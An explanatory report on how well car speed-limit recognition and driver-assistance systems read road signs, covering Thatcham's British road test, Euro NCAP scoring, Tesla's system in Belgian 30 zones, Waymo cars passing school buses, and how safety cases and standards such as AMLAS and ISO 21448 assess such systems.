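In June 2026, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, published the results of a road test of the MG ZS, Tesla Model Y and BMW i5. Its staff drove the cars for more than three weeks and just over 4,500 miles (7,200 km), according to Auto Express's *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. They measured accuracy by distance, as in the EU test, and also recorded whether the display was correct each time the limit changed. They disregarded delays of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

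| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39 percent | 90.3 percent |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98 percent | 82.6 percent |
| MG ZS | 91.3 percent | 74.3 percent |

All three cars scored above 90 percent when measured by distance, but the MG was wrong at about one in four limit changes. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that the minimum should probably be 90 percent of limit changes. The Commission proposed a similar minimum in 2020 and then dropped it, but its draft counted every sign passed, including signs that repeat the current limit. A car that already shows the right limit is very unlikely to get a repeat sign wrong, so it would usually score higher under the draft.

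The cars' errors also differed in size. The Tesla's were usually 10 mph (16 km/h) too high or too low, while the BMW's were much larger. The BMW made the fewest errors, but one of its errors could put a driver in more danger than one of the Tesla's. The Tesla had trouble with electronic signs and in the countryside, where its map data were poorer.

All three cars displayed limits that do not exist on British roads (5, 10, 15 and 100 mph). Some of the low readings may have come from real signs, since British car parks and other private sites often have 5 or 10 mph signs. In that case the recogniser read the sign correctly, but the sign did not apply to the road. Al-Ani recommends in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) filtering out any reading that is not a recognised limit in the country. This would stop cruise control from acting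 on a 100 mph limit, but the car would still have to find the correct limit after rejecting the wrong one.

### How much the British test proves

Thatcham's results do not show that any of the cars broke the EU rule. That rule covers only roads in the EU, and its official sign catalogue contains only the signs of member states. A system could do worse in Britain because its developers put less work into British signs and maps. Thatcham may also have counted signs that were damaged or seen in bad weather, which the EU test leaves out. The MG, which scored 91.3 percent, might therefore score differently in an approval test.

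It is also unclear whether British law required these systems. Salisbury and Awan both report that ISA became mandatory in the UK in July 2024. But the RAC, a British motoring organisation, said at the time in *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July* that the requirement did not extend to cars sold in the UK.

Press reports of the test give neither the route nor the number of limit changes, so readers can estimate the margin of error only roughly. If the three cars shared the distance equally and met 30 changes per 100 km, each met about 720. The margin of error would then be about two percentage points for the BMW and three for the MG. If the cars kept repeating a route with only 100 different changes, the margins could be as large as six and nine points. The 16-point difference between the BMW and the MG would be hard to attribute to chance in either case,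 but the difference of about 8 points between the BMW and the Tesla could be chance in the second.

Thatcham says that the three systems represent 10 percent of those in new cars. More driving in the same cars would still leave the other 90 percent untested. The results show that a car can be right for more than 90 percent of the distance and still get a quarter of limit changes wrong, but they do not show how common this is.

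Thatcham Research also has a stake in the results. It describes itself as independent and advises motorists, insurers and carmakers. It plans to use the results in a risk rating it produces for insurers. It is also a partner of Euro NCAP and, according to its *Assisted Driving Gradings for three new vehicles released*, played a prominent part in designing Euro NCAP's assessments of assisted driving. An organisation that rates cars gains from showing that the official test misses important differences between them. This is a good reason to want the route and the full list of errors published, though it doesn't suggest that Thatcham's counts are wrong.

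### Accuracy by distance and by limit changes

The gap between the two scores depends on how long each error lasts. If the speed limit changes 30 times over 100 km and a car shows the wrong limit for 500 metres after three of those changes, it is right for 98.5 percent of the distance but at only 90 percent of the changes. These figures are almost the same as the BMW's.

In general,

share of distance wrong = share of changes wrong × (average length of an error / average distance between changes)

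In the example, the average distance between changes is 3.33 km, so the display shows a wrong limit for 10 percent × (0.5 / 3.33), or 1.5 percent, of the distance. The two scores are equal only if the average distance for which a wrong limit stays on the display equals the average distance between changes. The table shows the results for other errors on the same 100 km.

| Errors | Correct by distance | Correct by limit changes |
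|---|---|---|
| 3 changes wrong for 500 m each | 98.5 percent | 90 percent |
| 3 changes wrong for 3 km each | 91 percent | 90 percent |
| 9 changes wrong for 500 m each | 95.5 percent | 70 percent |
| 1 change wrong for 10 km | 90 percent | 96.7 percent |

All four cars reach the EU's overall pass mark. The car in the third row gets nearly a third of the changes wrong but has a better distance score than the second and fourth cars.

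The formula also gives the average length of an error in Thatcham's results. The BMW was wrong for 1.61 percent of the distance and at 9.7 percent of the changes, so an average error lasted about a sixth of the distance between changes. The fraction was about an eighth for the Tesla and a third for the MG. If the limit changed every 3.33 km, an average error lasted about 400 metres in the Tesla, 550 metres in the BMW and 1.1 km in the MG. The MG made more errors than the BMW and took longer to correct them. This calculation assumes that every error began at a real change of limit. If the cars also displayed false limits between changes, the average error was shorter.

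Distance is the better measure of how often the display is right when a driver glances at it. It also shows how long an error stays on the display, which matters if someone drives at the displayed limit. The EU sets a separate minimum for each type of road, so a good result on motorways cannot make up for a very bad one in towns. This reduces the influence of long stretches under an unchanged limit, though most of the distance within a town may still be under a single limit.

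Counting limit changes is a better test of the recogniser, because a change is when the car has to read or infer something new. It is also when a warning is most useful and cruise control changes speed. Drivers have a reason to switch off a system that is often wrong at these moments. But an error lasting three seconds counts the same as one lasting ten minutes. The result also depends on what the testers count as an event. If they count only real changes, false limits displayed between those changes do not affect the score.

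An average can hide dangerous errors under either measure. Suppose the 400 km approval route has 120 changes of limit, ten of which are the beginnings of 300-metre school zones. A car that misses only the school zones is wrong for 3 km and at ten changes, so it scores 99.25 percent by distance and nearly 92 percent by limit changes. It would pass the EU's test and one that required 90 percent of changes. A regulator who wants to protect children at schools has to set a separate requirement for school-zone signs.

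Neither measure reflects the size of an error. For a dashboard display, distance accuracy and a count of wrong changes together describe performance adequately. For cruise control, testers should also report how far each wrong limit was from the right one, and separately list the wrong limits that were high enough to make the car accelerate.

### Euro NCAP's new road assessment

Euro NCAP's consumer ratings did not distinguish the MG from the BMW either. According to Autocar, its earlier assessment included a 60-mile (97 km) drive on mixed roads and further checks on a test track. It rated the speed assistance of both the 2024 MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, whose rating also covers the i5, as "adequate". On a drive of that length with 30 changes per 100 km, a car as accurate as the MG would make about seven errors and one as accurate as the BMW about three, a difference that could easily be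 due to chance.

Euro NCAP is introducing a road assessment that covers about 1,200 miles (1,900 km) in at least three European countries, nearly five times the length of the EU's approval drive. Sensors inside and outside each car will record how its assistance systems respond to signs and road conditions. Because Euro NCAP scores events as well as distance, a long drive will no longer mask brief errors.

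With 30 changes per 100 km, the new assessment would include about 580 changes, enough to distinguish a car that gets 90 percent of them right from one that gets 95 percent. That is far too few to demonstrate a very low error rate, since even a perfect result would show only that the car gets fewer than about one change in 190 wrong.

A carmaker can legally sell a car that scores badly in the assessment, as long as it has passed the approval test, so the incentive to improve accuracy depends on how many points it is worth. In a draft of the protocol, Euro NCAP (2024) gave speed assistance 20 of the 40 points for vehicle assistance. Only 4 of the 20 were for the accuracy of the speed limit, with 3 for more advanced speed limits, 3 for information about local hazards, 2 for system updates and 8 for controlling the car's speed. A car could therefore lose every point for accuracy and still earn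 36 of the 40.

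## What errors in everyday use have shown

Approval and rating tests follow planned routes. Once a system is on sale, people also drive with it on streets that no tester chose, and they may switch it off. Errors found in everyday use are harder to count than test errors, but some of them would never appear in a test of sign recognition.

### A correct reading and a wrong limit

Tesla Assisted Driving, formerly called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, accelerates and brakes on most roads while the driver supervises. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it in April 2026, and Belgium and several other countries followed. In July, Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested it for three days over about 400 km, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds*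 (2026). The group looked mainly at streets with low speed limits, so its results do not describe the system's driving in general.

Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) reports that in Brussels the car exceeded the limit on 55 percent of the 30 km/h stretches tested, and averaged 44 km/h on the stretches where it sped. If it averaged 27 km/h on the other 45 percent, where it kept to the limit, its overall average would be about 36 km/h. The speeding is still serious. The group cites a World Health Organization estimate that a car travelling at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to kill a pedestrian it hits as one travelling at 30 km/h. In residential zones with a 20 km/h limit, the car was too fast in 42 percent of cases.

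In the great majority of the 30 zones, the car showed the driver the wrong limit. In many of these zones, it had recognised the 30 sign correctly but then displayed 50. A benchmark would count each of these readings as a success, because the error arose after the software had read the sign.

Johanna.be does not identify the step that failed, but at least two explanations are plausible. The software may have treated a zone sign like an ordinary speed-limit sign. In Belgium, an ordinary sign applies as far as the next junction, whereas a zone sign applies in every street until another sign ends the zone, so software that confused the two would go back to 50 km/h at the first corner. Alternatively, the map may have been out of date. According to the Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30*, 30 km/h is the general rule in the city, with limits of 50 or 70 km/h on certain major roads. A map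 that still had 50 as the default would conflict with a correct sign reading on most streets.

Engineers could tell these two faults apart by recording the camera's reading, the map's limit and the displayed limit separately. If the display changes from 30 to 50 at a junction, the software probably ended the zone too early. If it shows 50 while the car is passing the 30 sign, the map has probably overridden the camera. More training on pictures of signs would not fix either fault.

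Speed limits that depend on the time of day cause trouble too. An account of 100 days with Tesla's system, published by the University of Queensland (2026), lists school zones among the situations the system handled badly.

### Speeding by mistake and by design

A Tesla may also exceed a limit it has determined correctly. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) describes a "Speed Offset" setting, with which drivers choose how far the car may exceed the posted limit. The Swedish Transport Administration recommends a vote against EU approval unless Tesla removes this setting. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of the company's evidence for European regulators, says Tesla has also asked regulators to let the car exceed the detected limit in certain cases to keep up with traffic. A speed of 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone could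 therefore result from a wrong limit, the driver's setting or the speed of other cars, and a test that recorded only speed could not distinguish these causes.

In September Tesla released a study that found its cars do not speed excessively and match the surrounding traffic. An analysis in the Tesla collection supports the same conclusion, using 708 randomly chosen moments from drives by Tesla engineers in Europe. Tesla excluded moments in slow traffic, which left 680. In 98 percent of these, the car was no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it. In the other 12, it was slightly faster than the median but slower than the fastest vehicle.

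Tesla's analysis can't be used to rebut the Belgian findings, because it included only moments when the car was going faster than the limit the software had determined. If the software wrongly determines that the limit is 50 in a 30 zone, a car doing 44 is below that limit and is left out. Tesla also included only moments when another vehicle was nearby, whereas Johanna.be found the highest speeds when traffic was flowing freely. Matching the speed of traffic is also a weak defence on a street where most drivers break the limit.

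Tesla also had safety drivers repeat fixed routes in six European cities in 2025. The system passed 3,471 of 3,539 tests at digital speed signs, or 98.08 percent, and 2,516 of 2,707 at stop signs, or 92.94 percent. A "pass" means the driver did not need to intervene. It does not directly measure whether the car had the right speed limit, because a driver who overlooked a wrong number on the screen would have recorded a pass.

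The 98 percent also comes from few signs. Tesla drove the six routes 611 times and met about six digital speed signs per run, so there were probably only a few dozen different ones. The failures were unevenly spread across the daytime results, which Tesla lists in several groups, apparently one per city. The system failed none of 1,344 tests in one group but 33 of 248 (13 percent) in another, so a driver in that second city would have met far more errors than the average suggests.

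### What a clean crash record can hide

Tesla's engineers drove about a million miles in Europe with the system on and observed no collision that they attributed to it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Tesla's European customers, driving recent cars themselves, would probably have covered the same distance without a major collision. Tesla reports that these customers have from 0.12 major collisions per million miles on motorways to 0.62 on minor local roads. With the engineers' mix of roads, they would have had about 0.25 in a million miles, which gives a 78 percent chance of having none.

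Far more data come from the United States, where customers drove nearly two billion miles with the system in 2025. Tesla reports 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile than in recent Teslas driven manually, depending on the type of road. But the company could not adjust for weather, traffic or time of day, and drivers may switch the system on when driving is easy. Tesla says the comparisons are not causal estimates. The figures also reflect the car and driver together, so if the driver brakes every time the car misses a school zone, the crash rate stays low even though the software is still making the error.

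*Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (The News International, 2026) reports that seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters the European sample was too small to compare crash rates. Tesla had instead used measures such as hard braking, horn use and indicator use, some of which the researchers considered poor indicators of danger. None of these measures would detect a car driving smoothly past a school at 44 km/h.

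### The regulators' answers

Johanna.be sent its report to RDW and the Flemish transport ministry on 7 September and asked both to reconsider their approvals. RDW replied that it would consider the report as part of its monitoring, and that conclusions about a vehicle need a thorough evaluation of all the information and context. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* cites more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and a comparison of European driving data from Teslas with and without the system.

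A spokesperson for the Flemish ministry called it "a learning system" that adapts over time, and said that the driver "remains 100% responsible". Later updates cannot protect a child who crosses the road before they arrive. The spokesperson is right that the driver is legally responsible, and Tesla's manual also tells drivers not to rely solely on the system for speed limits. But drivers can only correct errors they notice, and a screen showing 50 makes it harder to notice that the system missed a 30 sign.

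Claims Journal reports that the group also found the car cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists. It often gave way to them, but it tried to overtake cyclists in streets where Belgian law forbids it.

The committee of EU member states set aside 25 minutes on 6 October to discuss approving Tesla's driver-assistance software across the bloc, though it could have held a vote that day, according to Loupia's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (2026). Approval needs 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany's transport minister backed approval in October, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026), and France followed on 4 December, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).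 The Commission has confirmed that Tesla must first make changes relevant to safety, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. As of early December the committee had not voted, but it might do so at its meeting on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

### Driverless cars and school buses

American school buses carry a stop sign on a hinged arm. When children get on or off, the bus driver swings the arm out and red lights flash, and other traffic must normally stop until the arm folds back. This sign is difficult for a driverless car because it appears suddenly, is attached to a vehicle and is not on any map.

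In October 2025 the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a bus that was letting children off. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking the driveway the car was leaving, and that the bus's sign and lights were out of the car's view. By late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. At least five came after Waymo said it had updated the software. In December the company recalled about 3,000 cars; the recall consisted of a software update that it had already installed. The district recorded further cases after the recall, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

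Waymo pointed out that none of the cars in Austin had hit anyone, and its general record is good. In 2025 its researchers reported far fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had in the same places. The cars could still have a serious fault. Suppose that a child steps into the path of one in every 1,000 cars that illegally pass a bus, and that the car then hits the child. Twenty violations would have a 98 percent chance of injuring no one. A fleet 100 times as large would commit 2,000 violations in the same period and hit two children on average. The company might still have prevented many more injuries elsewhere, but the remaining risk would fall on schoolchildren, which Koopman's condition about identifiable groups is meant to rule out.

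Human drivers pass stopped buses too, and Waymo said that its cars do better. That may be true, but checking it requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. Twenty violations would be 1 percent of 2,000 encounters but 0.01 percent of 200,000.

The comparison with people also leaves out what happens after the first offence. The district's police said that almost none of the drivers caught once by its bus cameras reoffended. When a driverless car makes the mistake, every car with the same software is liable to repeat it, and punishing one of them does not prevent that. The software has to be fixed, and the fix needs its own test. If the old version illegally passed one stopped bus in 500, it would take about 15,000 stopped buses without a violation to show with 95 percent confidence that the new version is ten times better.

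### Drivers who switch the system off

Speed assistance in an ordinary car can help only if the driver leaves it on. Thatcham Research tested three cars, which were wrong at between one in ten and one in four changes of speed limit. Its chief executive believes that such errors lead drivers to switch the assistance off (Doyle, 2026, *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them*). This is an expert's judgement, given without a survey or usage figures.

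Usage data for other warnings suggest that drivers accept some warnings, but that many reject one that interrupts them often and seldom seems to help. When IIHS researchers inspected nearly 1,000 cars brought to American dealers for servicing, they found that owners had left front crash prevention on in 93 percent of the cars, but lane-keeping systems in only 51 percent.

The British magazine Auto Express tested driver assistance in seven big-selling cars in November 2026. Gibson introduces the results in *Car ADAS megatest* by writing that speed assistance and driver monitoring are "making car owners mad". In a related test of seven cars, *Hands-free assisted driving megatest*, McNamara used a 37-mile (60 km) route. If the speed limit changes 30 times per 100 km, a car that gets 90 percent of the changes right makes about two errors on that route, or about nine in a working week for an owner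 who drives that far every day.

How annoying the errors are depends on the driver. For someone who never exceeds the limit, every warning is false. Suppose a careful driver passes 20 changes of limit a day, the car shows too low a limit at one of them, and the driver unintentionally speeds once every ten days. That driver hears about ten false warnings for each useful one. A driver who speeds several times a day hears mostly correct warnings, but may switch the system off because of them. Better sign recognition would persuade the careful driver to keep using the system, but probably not the driver who often speeds.

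EU manufacturers must report how long the system is on and how often drivers override it. These data could show how common deactivation is, but not why drivers turn the system off. A driver who accelerates past a displayed limit of 30 may be speeding, or may be driving correctly in a 50 zone that the car has misread. The manufacturer would have to check a sample of overrides against the real limit to find out which.

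### How many lives an imperfect system could save

ETSC has long argued that speed assistance in every car could reduce road deaths by 20 percent. In 2005 the researchers Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate estimated that in Great Britain a system that made it impossible to exceed the limit would prevent 37 percent of fatal crashes, and that one that only advised the driver would prevent about half as many. The European Commission's figure of 25,000 lives saved by 2038 is sometimes quoted for speed assistance, but it covers the whole package of safety equipment that the EU made mandatory, including emergency braking.

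Such estimates need a discount for errors and for drivers who switch the system off. Take ETSC's 20 percent as the benefit of a system that is always on and always right. If it is on for 70 percent of driving and right 90 percent of the time, and if these are independent of where the danger lies, the reduction is

20 percent × 0.7 × 0.9 = 12.6 percent

With 90 percent accuracy and 70 percent use, the system would still prevent about 2,500 of the EU's roughly 20,000 road deaths a year. Raising accuracy to 98 percent would increase the reduction in deaths to 13.7 percent, while raising use to 80 percent instead would increase it to 14.4 percent. Accuracy is therefore valuable partly because people are more likely to leave an accurate system on.

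The assumption of independence is probably too optimistic. If the drivers who switch the system off are the fastest and cause half of the deaths it could prevent, the reduction falls to 9 percent. The calculation also leaves out any deaths the system causes, for instance when cruise control accelerates to a limit that is too high.

### Errors that nobody counts

Reports from the road can prove that a fault exists, and one video of a car showing 50 beside a 30 sign is enough. Such reports are much worse at showing how often the fault occurs, because an error is counted only if someone notices it. Austin's violations became known because the district's buses have cameras that record passing cars. A city without such cameras might have had just as many violations and reported none.

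Comparing two independent sources gives a rough estimate of how many errors neither has recorded. Suppose a carmaker's logs contain 20 misread school zones in a city, local volunteers find 10, and 5 are on both lists. The logs then contain half of the volunteers' cases. If they also contain half of all cases, the true number is about 40, although the two lists together contain only 25. This estimate is probably too low, because the same conspicuous errors are likely to appear on both lists.

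Someone also has to investigate the errors that occur in use. In the Waymo case, NHTSA could demand information from the company and the NTSB could examine the causes independently. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* points out that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB for assisted driving. ETSC has called for independent investigations with public findings. Without such investigations, regulators depend heavily on manufacturers' data and small tests by advocacy groups.

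Software updates limit how long this evidence stays valid. Johanna.be tested the version in its car in July, Tesla's route tests date from 2025, and the version Europe approves may differ from both. A carmaker that wants to use field data as evidence should therefore record the software version with every error and every kilometre driven, and drive the same Brussels streets again after each update.

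## How the evidence is combined in a safety case

These tests give a carmaker many results that measure different things, such as error counts on real signs, a monitor's false-alarm rate and reports from customers' cars. A safety case connects these results to the decision whether to sell the system. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions.

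A safety case consists of claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that can turn out to be false, such as "cruise control rarely adopts a wrong speed limit". Evidence can be a test result, a proof, a log or an expert's review. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including the assumptions that reasoning depends on. Engineers usually start with one claim about the whole system and divide it into smaller ones until a single set of results can support each one.

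A benchmark report contains evidence but no argument. An accuracy of 98 percent on test images supports a claim about cruise control only if someone also justifies every step from the classifier's label to the car's speed.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with a written argument. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports applications in healthcare, aerospace and the car industry.

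| Stage | What the team does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Decides which of the car's safety requirements depend on the network | Descriptions of the car, the network's role and the operating conditions |
| Safety requirements | Turns these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | Expert reviews or simulations showing that the requirements are adequate |
| Data | Specifies and collects separate data for development, internal tests and verification | A log of how the team collected the data, and checks of their quality |
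| Training | Chooses and trains a network | A log of decisions and reasons, and the internal test results |
| Verification | Tests each requirement, or proves that the network meets it | Results on data that the developers have never seen |
| Deployment | Installs the network in the car and tests the whole system | Test drives or simulations, and a log of expected errors and the car's response to each |

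The team takes the acceptable level of risk from the safety analysis of the whole car, not from AMLAS. If a map or a driver can correct the network's errors, the requirements for the network may be more lenient. The AMLAS case assumes that these requirements are right, so the carmaker must justify them in a safety case for the complete car. York's companion method for this, SACE, has eight stages, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

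The team has to distinguish between errors when it writes the requirements. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 does less harm than reading it as 70. A carmaker therefore needs a separate, stricter limit for readings that are too high.

The data must be relevant to the operating conditions, complete, accurately labelled and balanced. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a recogniser for 43 types of sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. The German benchmark has 12,630 test images, too few for one of each. The team may leave gaps, but it must list them and explain why they are acceptable. If it has no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning, it might argue that the network reads half-hidden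 signs in dry weather and fully visible ones in rain. That argument fails if rain and obstruction together are much worse than either alone.

Accurate labels matter more as the permitted error rate falls. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which a model's errors fell by 30 percent when specialists settled the correct labels among themselves instead of taking a majority vote. If a carmaker tests a perfect recogniser on 15,000 signs but its staff have mislabelled one in 1,000, the recogniser will appear to make 15 errors and fail a test that allows none.

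During verification, the testers must keep their data hidden from the developers so that nobody can train the network on it. They should also look for realistic combinations of difficulties that are rare in ordinary recordings, such as fog and ice together with an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road.

Once the network is in the car, the software must check whether the assumptions behind the tests still hold. For example, if the team tested the network only in daylight, the car should measure the light and return control to the driver when it gets dark. The car must also tolerate the errors that the team expects. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that is right in 80 percent of images and compensates by using the majority result from successive images. A team that copied this design would still have to test whole sequences, because errors in successive images are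 often correlated.

### A safety case for cruise control

Suppose a carmaker wants cruise control to obey the speed limits read by the imagined recogniser, while the driver is still responsible and can override it. The top claim of the safety case could be that, in the approved countries and weather, cruise control acts on a wrong limit for at most one sign in 5,000. A real carmaker would derive this figure from the harm that wrong limits can do.

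| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser's final reading is wrong or missing for at most 2 percent of signs | At most 12 errors on 1,000 independent signs, with separate results for school zones, night and rain | A kind of sign that it nearly always misreads |
| The car uses the readings only in the approved operating conditions | Drives across borders and into fog, with logs of when the function switched off | A drive in thick fog with the function still on |
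| Safeguards catch at least 99 of every 100 errors and leave the speed to the driver | About 300 errors, all of them caught | Places where the map contains the same error |
| Drivers notice and correct most of the remaining errors | Trials with ordinary drivers, using the signs that the recogniser most often misreads | Drivers who stop looking for signs after a few weeks |
| These claims remain true after the car goes on sale | Regular checks of readings from customers' cars, for each software version | More errors than the tests predicted |

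The claims about the recogniser and the safeguards together give the permitted rate of one in 5,000. The drivers' corrections determine how much harm the remaining errors do, but they are not counted in that rate.

Dividing the top claim does not save any testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that the safeguards catch 99 of every 100 errors, the team needs to observe about 300 errors, and the safeguards must catch them all. A recogniser that misreads 2 percent of signs makes 300 errors in 15,000 signs, and a direct test of the complete system would need the same number of signs. If the recogniser misreads only 0.9 percent, the team needs about 33,000 signs to collect enough errors. It could find them faster in recordings of dirty signs or low sun, but would then have to show that the safeguards catch ordinary errors just as well. The division is still useful because the team can use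 it to see which part to improve if the system acts on too many wrong limits.

The team also loses confidence when it combines claims. If it demonstrates two claims with 95 percent confidence each, it can guarantee only 90 percent confidence in both together, because either test might have gone well by luck. With five such claims, the guarantee falls to 75 percent.

A benchmark score of 98 percent supports the claim that the classifier labels about 98 percent of similar cropped images correctly. That claim is narrower than the five sub-claims, none of which the score supports. The claim about the recogniser also allows a 2 percent error rate, but per sign on the road instead of per image.

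### A published case for a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) uses AMLAS to build a complete safety case for an emergency-braking system. The system's radar detects an object ahead, a neural network decides whether the object is a pedestrian, and the car brakes if it is. The system exists only in a driving simulator, and the researchers warn against using it in a real vehicle. They kept the operating conditions as simple as possible, with a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the case needed all 34 documents and datasets that AMLAS prescribes.

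The researchers identified two hazards. If the system misses a pedestrian, the person may die, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for no reason, that can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing to prevent it. They therefore added a monitor that rejects images unlike the training data. Someone writing a safety case for cruise control would likewise have to compare a misread sign that makes the car accelerate with one that slows it sharply on a motorway.

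The accuracy requirement is the least convincing part of the case. The network must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 percent accuracy. Borg and colleagues took the 93 percent figure from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance and checked in feasibility and system tests that it suited their system, but they did not calculate it from a tolerable number of collisions. The figure is therefore better evidence of what the network could achieve than of how accurate it must be to be safe.

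A second, much stronger requirement is that in 99 percent of sequences of five successive images, the network misses the pedestrian in no more than one image. If a network misses the pedestrian in 7 percent of images and the misses are independent, about 4 percent of sequences contain two or more misses, which is four times the permitted share. If it instead misses the pedestrian either in all five images of a sequence or in none, 7 percent of sequences fail. A carmaker could write a similar requirement for signs to reveal correlated errors, which per-image accuracy doesn't measure.

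The data are also more limited than they look. The researchers simulated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians but used only eight human figures. They rightly kept the figures in the training data out of the verification data, which left three for verification: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. For the system tests, they reduced 2,430 combinations of speed, distance, direction and appearance to 25 scenarios that cover every pair of values. These tests could miss an error that occurs only when three particular conditions coincide. Outsiders can find these weaknesses because the researchers published the safety case, the software and the data.

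### What the standards and the law require

Three standards guide this work for road vehicles, and none of them sets a minimum accuracy. ISO 21448 covers harm that a system can cause when nothing in it has broken, such as when a working camera misreads a half-hidden sign. A broken cable falls under the older ISO 26262. Borg and colleagues describe the ISO 21448 process as identifying hazardous situations, testing the known ones and searching for unknown ones, then changing the system until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching for signs. It does not cover deliberate attacks, such as stickers placed on signs, so a carmaker has to deal with those separately.

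ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to components that use AI. Each component must have safety requirements, controls on its data, an argument that it is safe enough, and monitoring in use. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, requires a safety case, an independent assessment, and measurements after release to check whether the claims still hold, but it leaves the pass marks to the manufacturer.

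It makes sense that these standards contain no figure, because the same recogniser may serve a dashboard display or a driverless car. But a manufacturer can follow every step and still choose a lenient target, so a reviewer should examine how the target was chosen before looking at the test results.

The EU's AI Act sets no figure either. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and their instructions to state how accurate they are. But it does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, which the Act exempts from most of its duties. Instead, the European Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The new dates do not make Article 15 apply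 directly to cars. The approval test for speed assistance remains the more concrete requirement.

The United Nations' draft rules for automated driving systems, which a UN working party approved in January 2026, rely more heavily on a safety case. A manufacturer would have to present one, have a system for managing safety, monitor its vehicles in use and report serious incidents. The rules would cover systems that take over the driving, such as a driverless car that obeys signs, but not cruise control supervised by a driver.

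### The traffic-sign profile on NIST's website

Carlton and Eshete's 2023 risk profile for traffic-sign recognition applies a voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards institute. NIST hosts the profile but, according to its *Use Cases*, does not validate or endorse any organisation's approach to using the framework. The profile is version 0.0, and Carlton and Eshete call it a thesis.

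They describe a simple architecture in which a camera supplies images, software separates the colours and selects regions that may contain signs, and a neural network classifies them. The profile is for cars that can drive themselves at least some of the time. It scores each risk by adding its likelihood, rated from 1 to 4, to its impact, rated from 1 to 3.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
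|---|---|---|---|
| A tree or another object hides a sign | Likely (3) | Major (3) | 6, critical |
| The car does not recognise a school bus's stop sign | Possible (2) | Major (3) | 5, high |
| The car does not recognise a sign held by a construction worker | Possible (2) | Major (3) | 5, high |
| The software identifies the wrong type of sign | Unlikely (1) | Major (3) | 4, moderate |
| The software misclassifies a sign because of a distribution shift | Unlikely (1) | Major (3) | 4, moderate |

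Carlton and Eshete recommend combining the camera with satellite positioning and stored sign data to handle hidden and fallen signs. They want developers to test school-bus signs both in simulation and on the road. This was a sensible precaution, as Waymo's cars passed school buses in Austin two years later. They also recommend a visible and audible alert when the system detects a fault, a log of all incidents, and a procedure for taking the system out of use if the manufacturer cannot reduce an unacceptable risk.

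Their scores are less useful. The profile requires a response plan only for high and critical risks. It rates wrong sign types and distribution shifts lower, so a manufacturer needs no plan for them, although experiments have repeatedly found both. The imagined recogniser makes an error every two and a half days, which is too often to call "unlikely". Adding the likelihood and severity scores is also misleading. A minor problem that is certain to occur scores 4 + 1 = 5, the same as a possible failure that could kill a child getting off a bus. A carmaker should replace the likelihood scores with measured error rates wherever it has them.

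Carlton and Eshete also ask for a system that performs more than ten times better than a human driver. They base this on a survey in which 57 percent of respondents said they would not fully trust an automated car even if it were ten times better. That scepticism does not establish which error rate is safe. Nobody can test the requirement, either, until someone has measured how often drivers misread or overlook the same signs.

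### How a safety case can mislead

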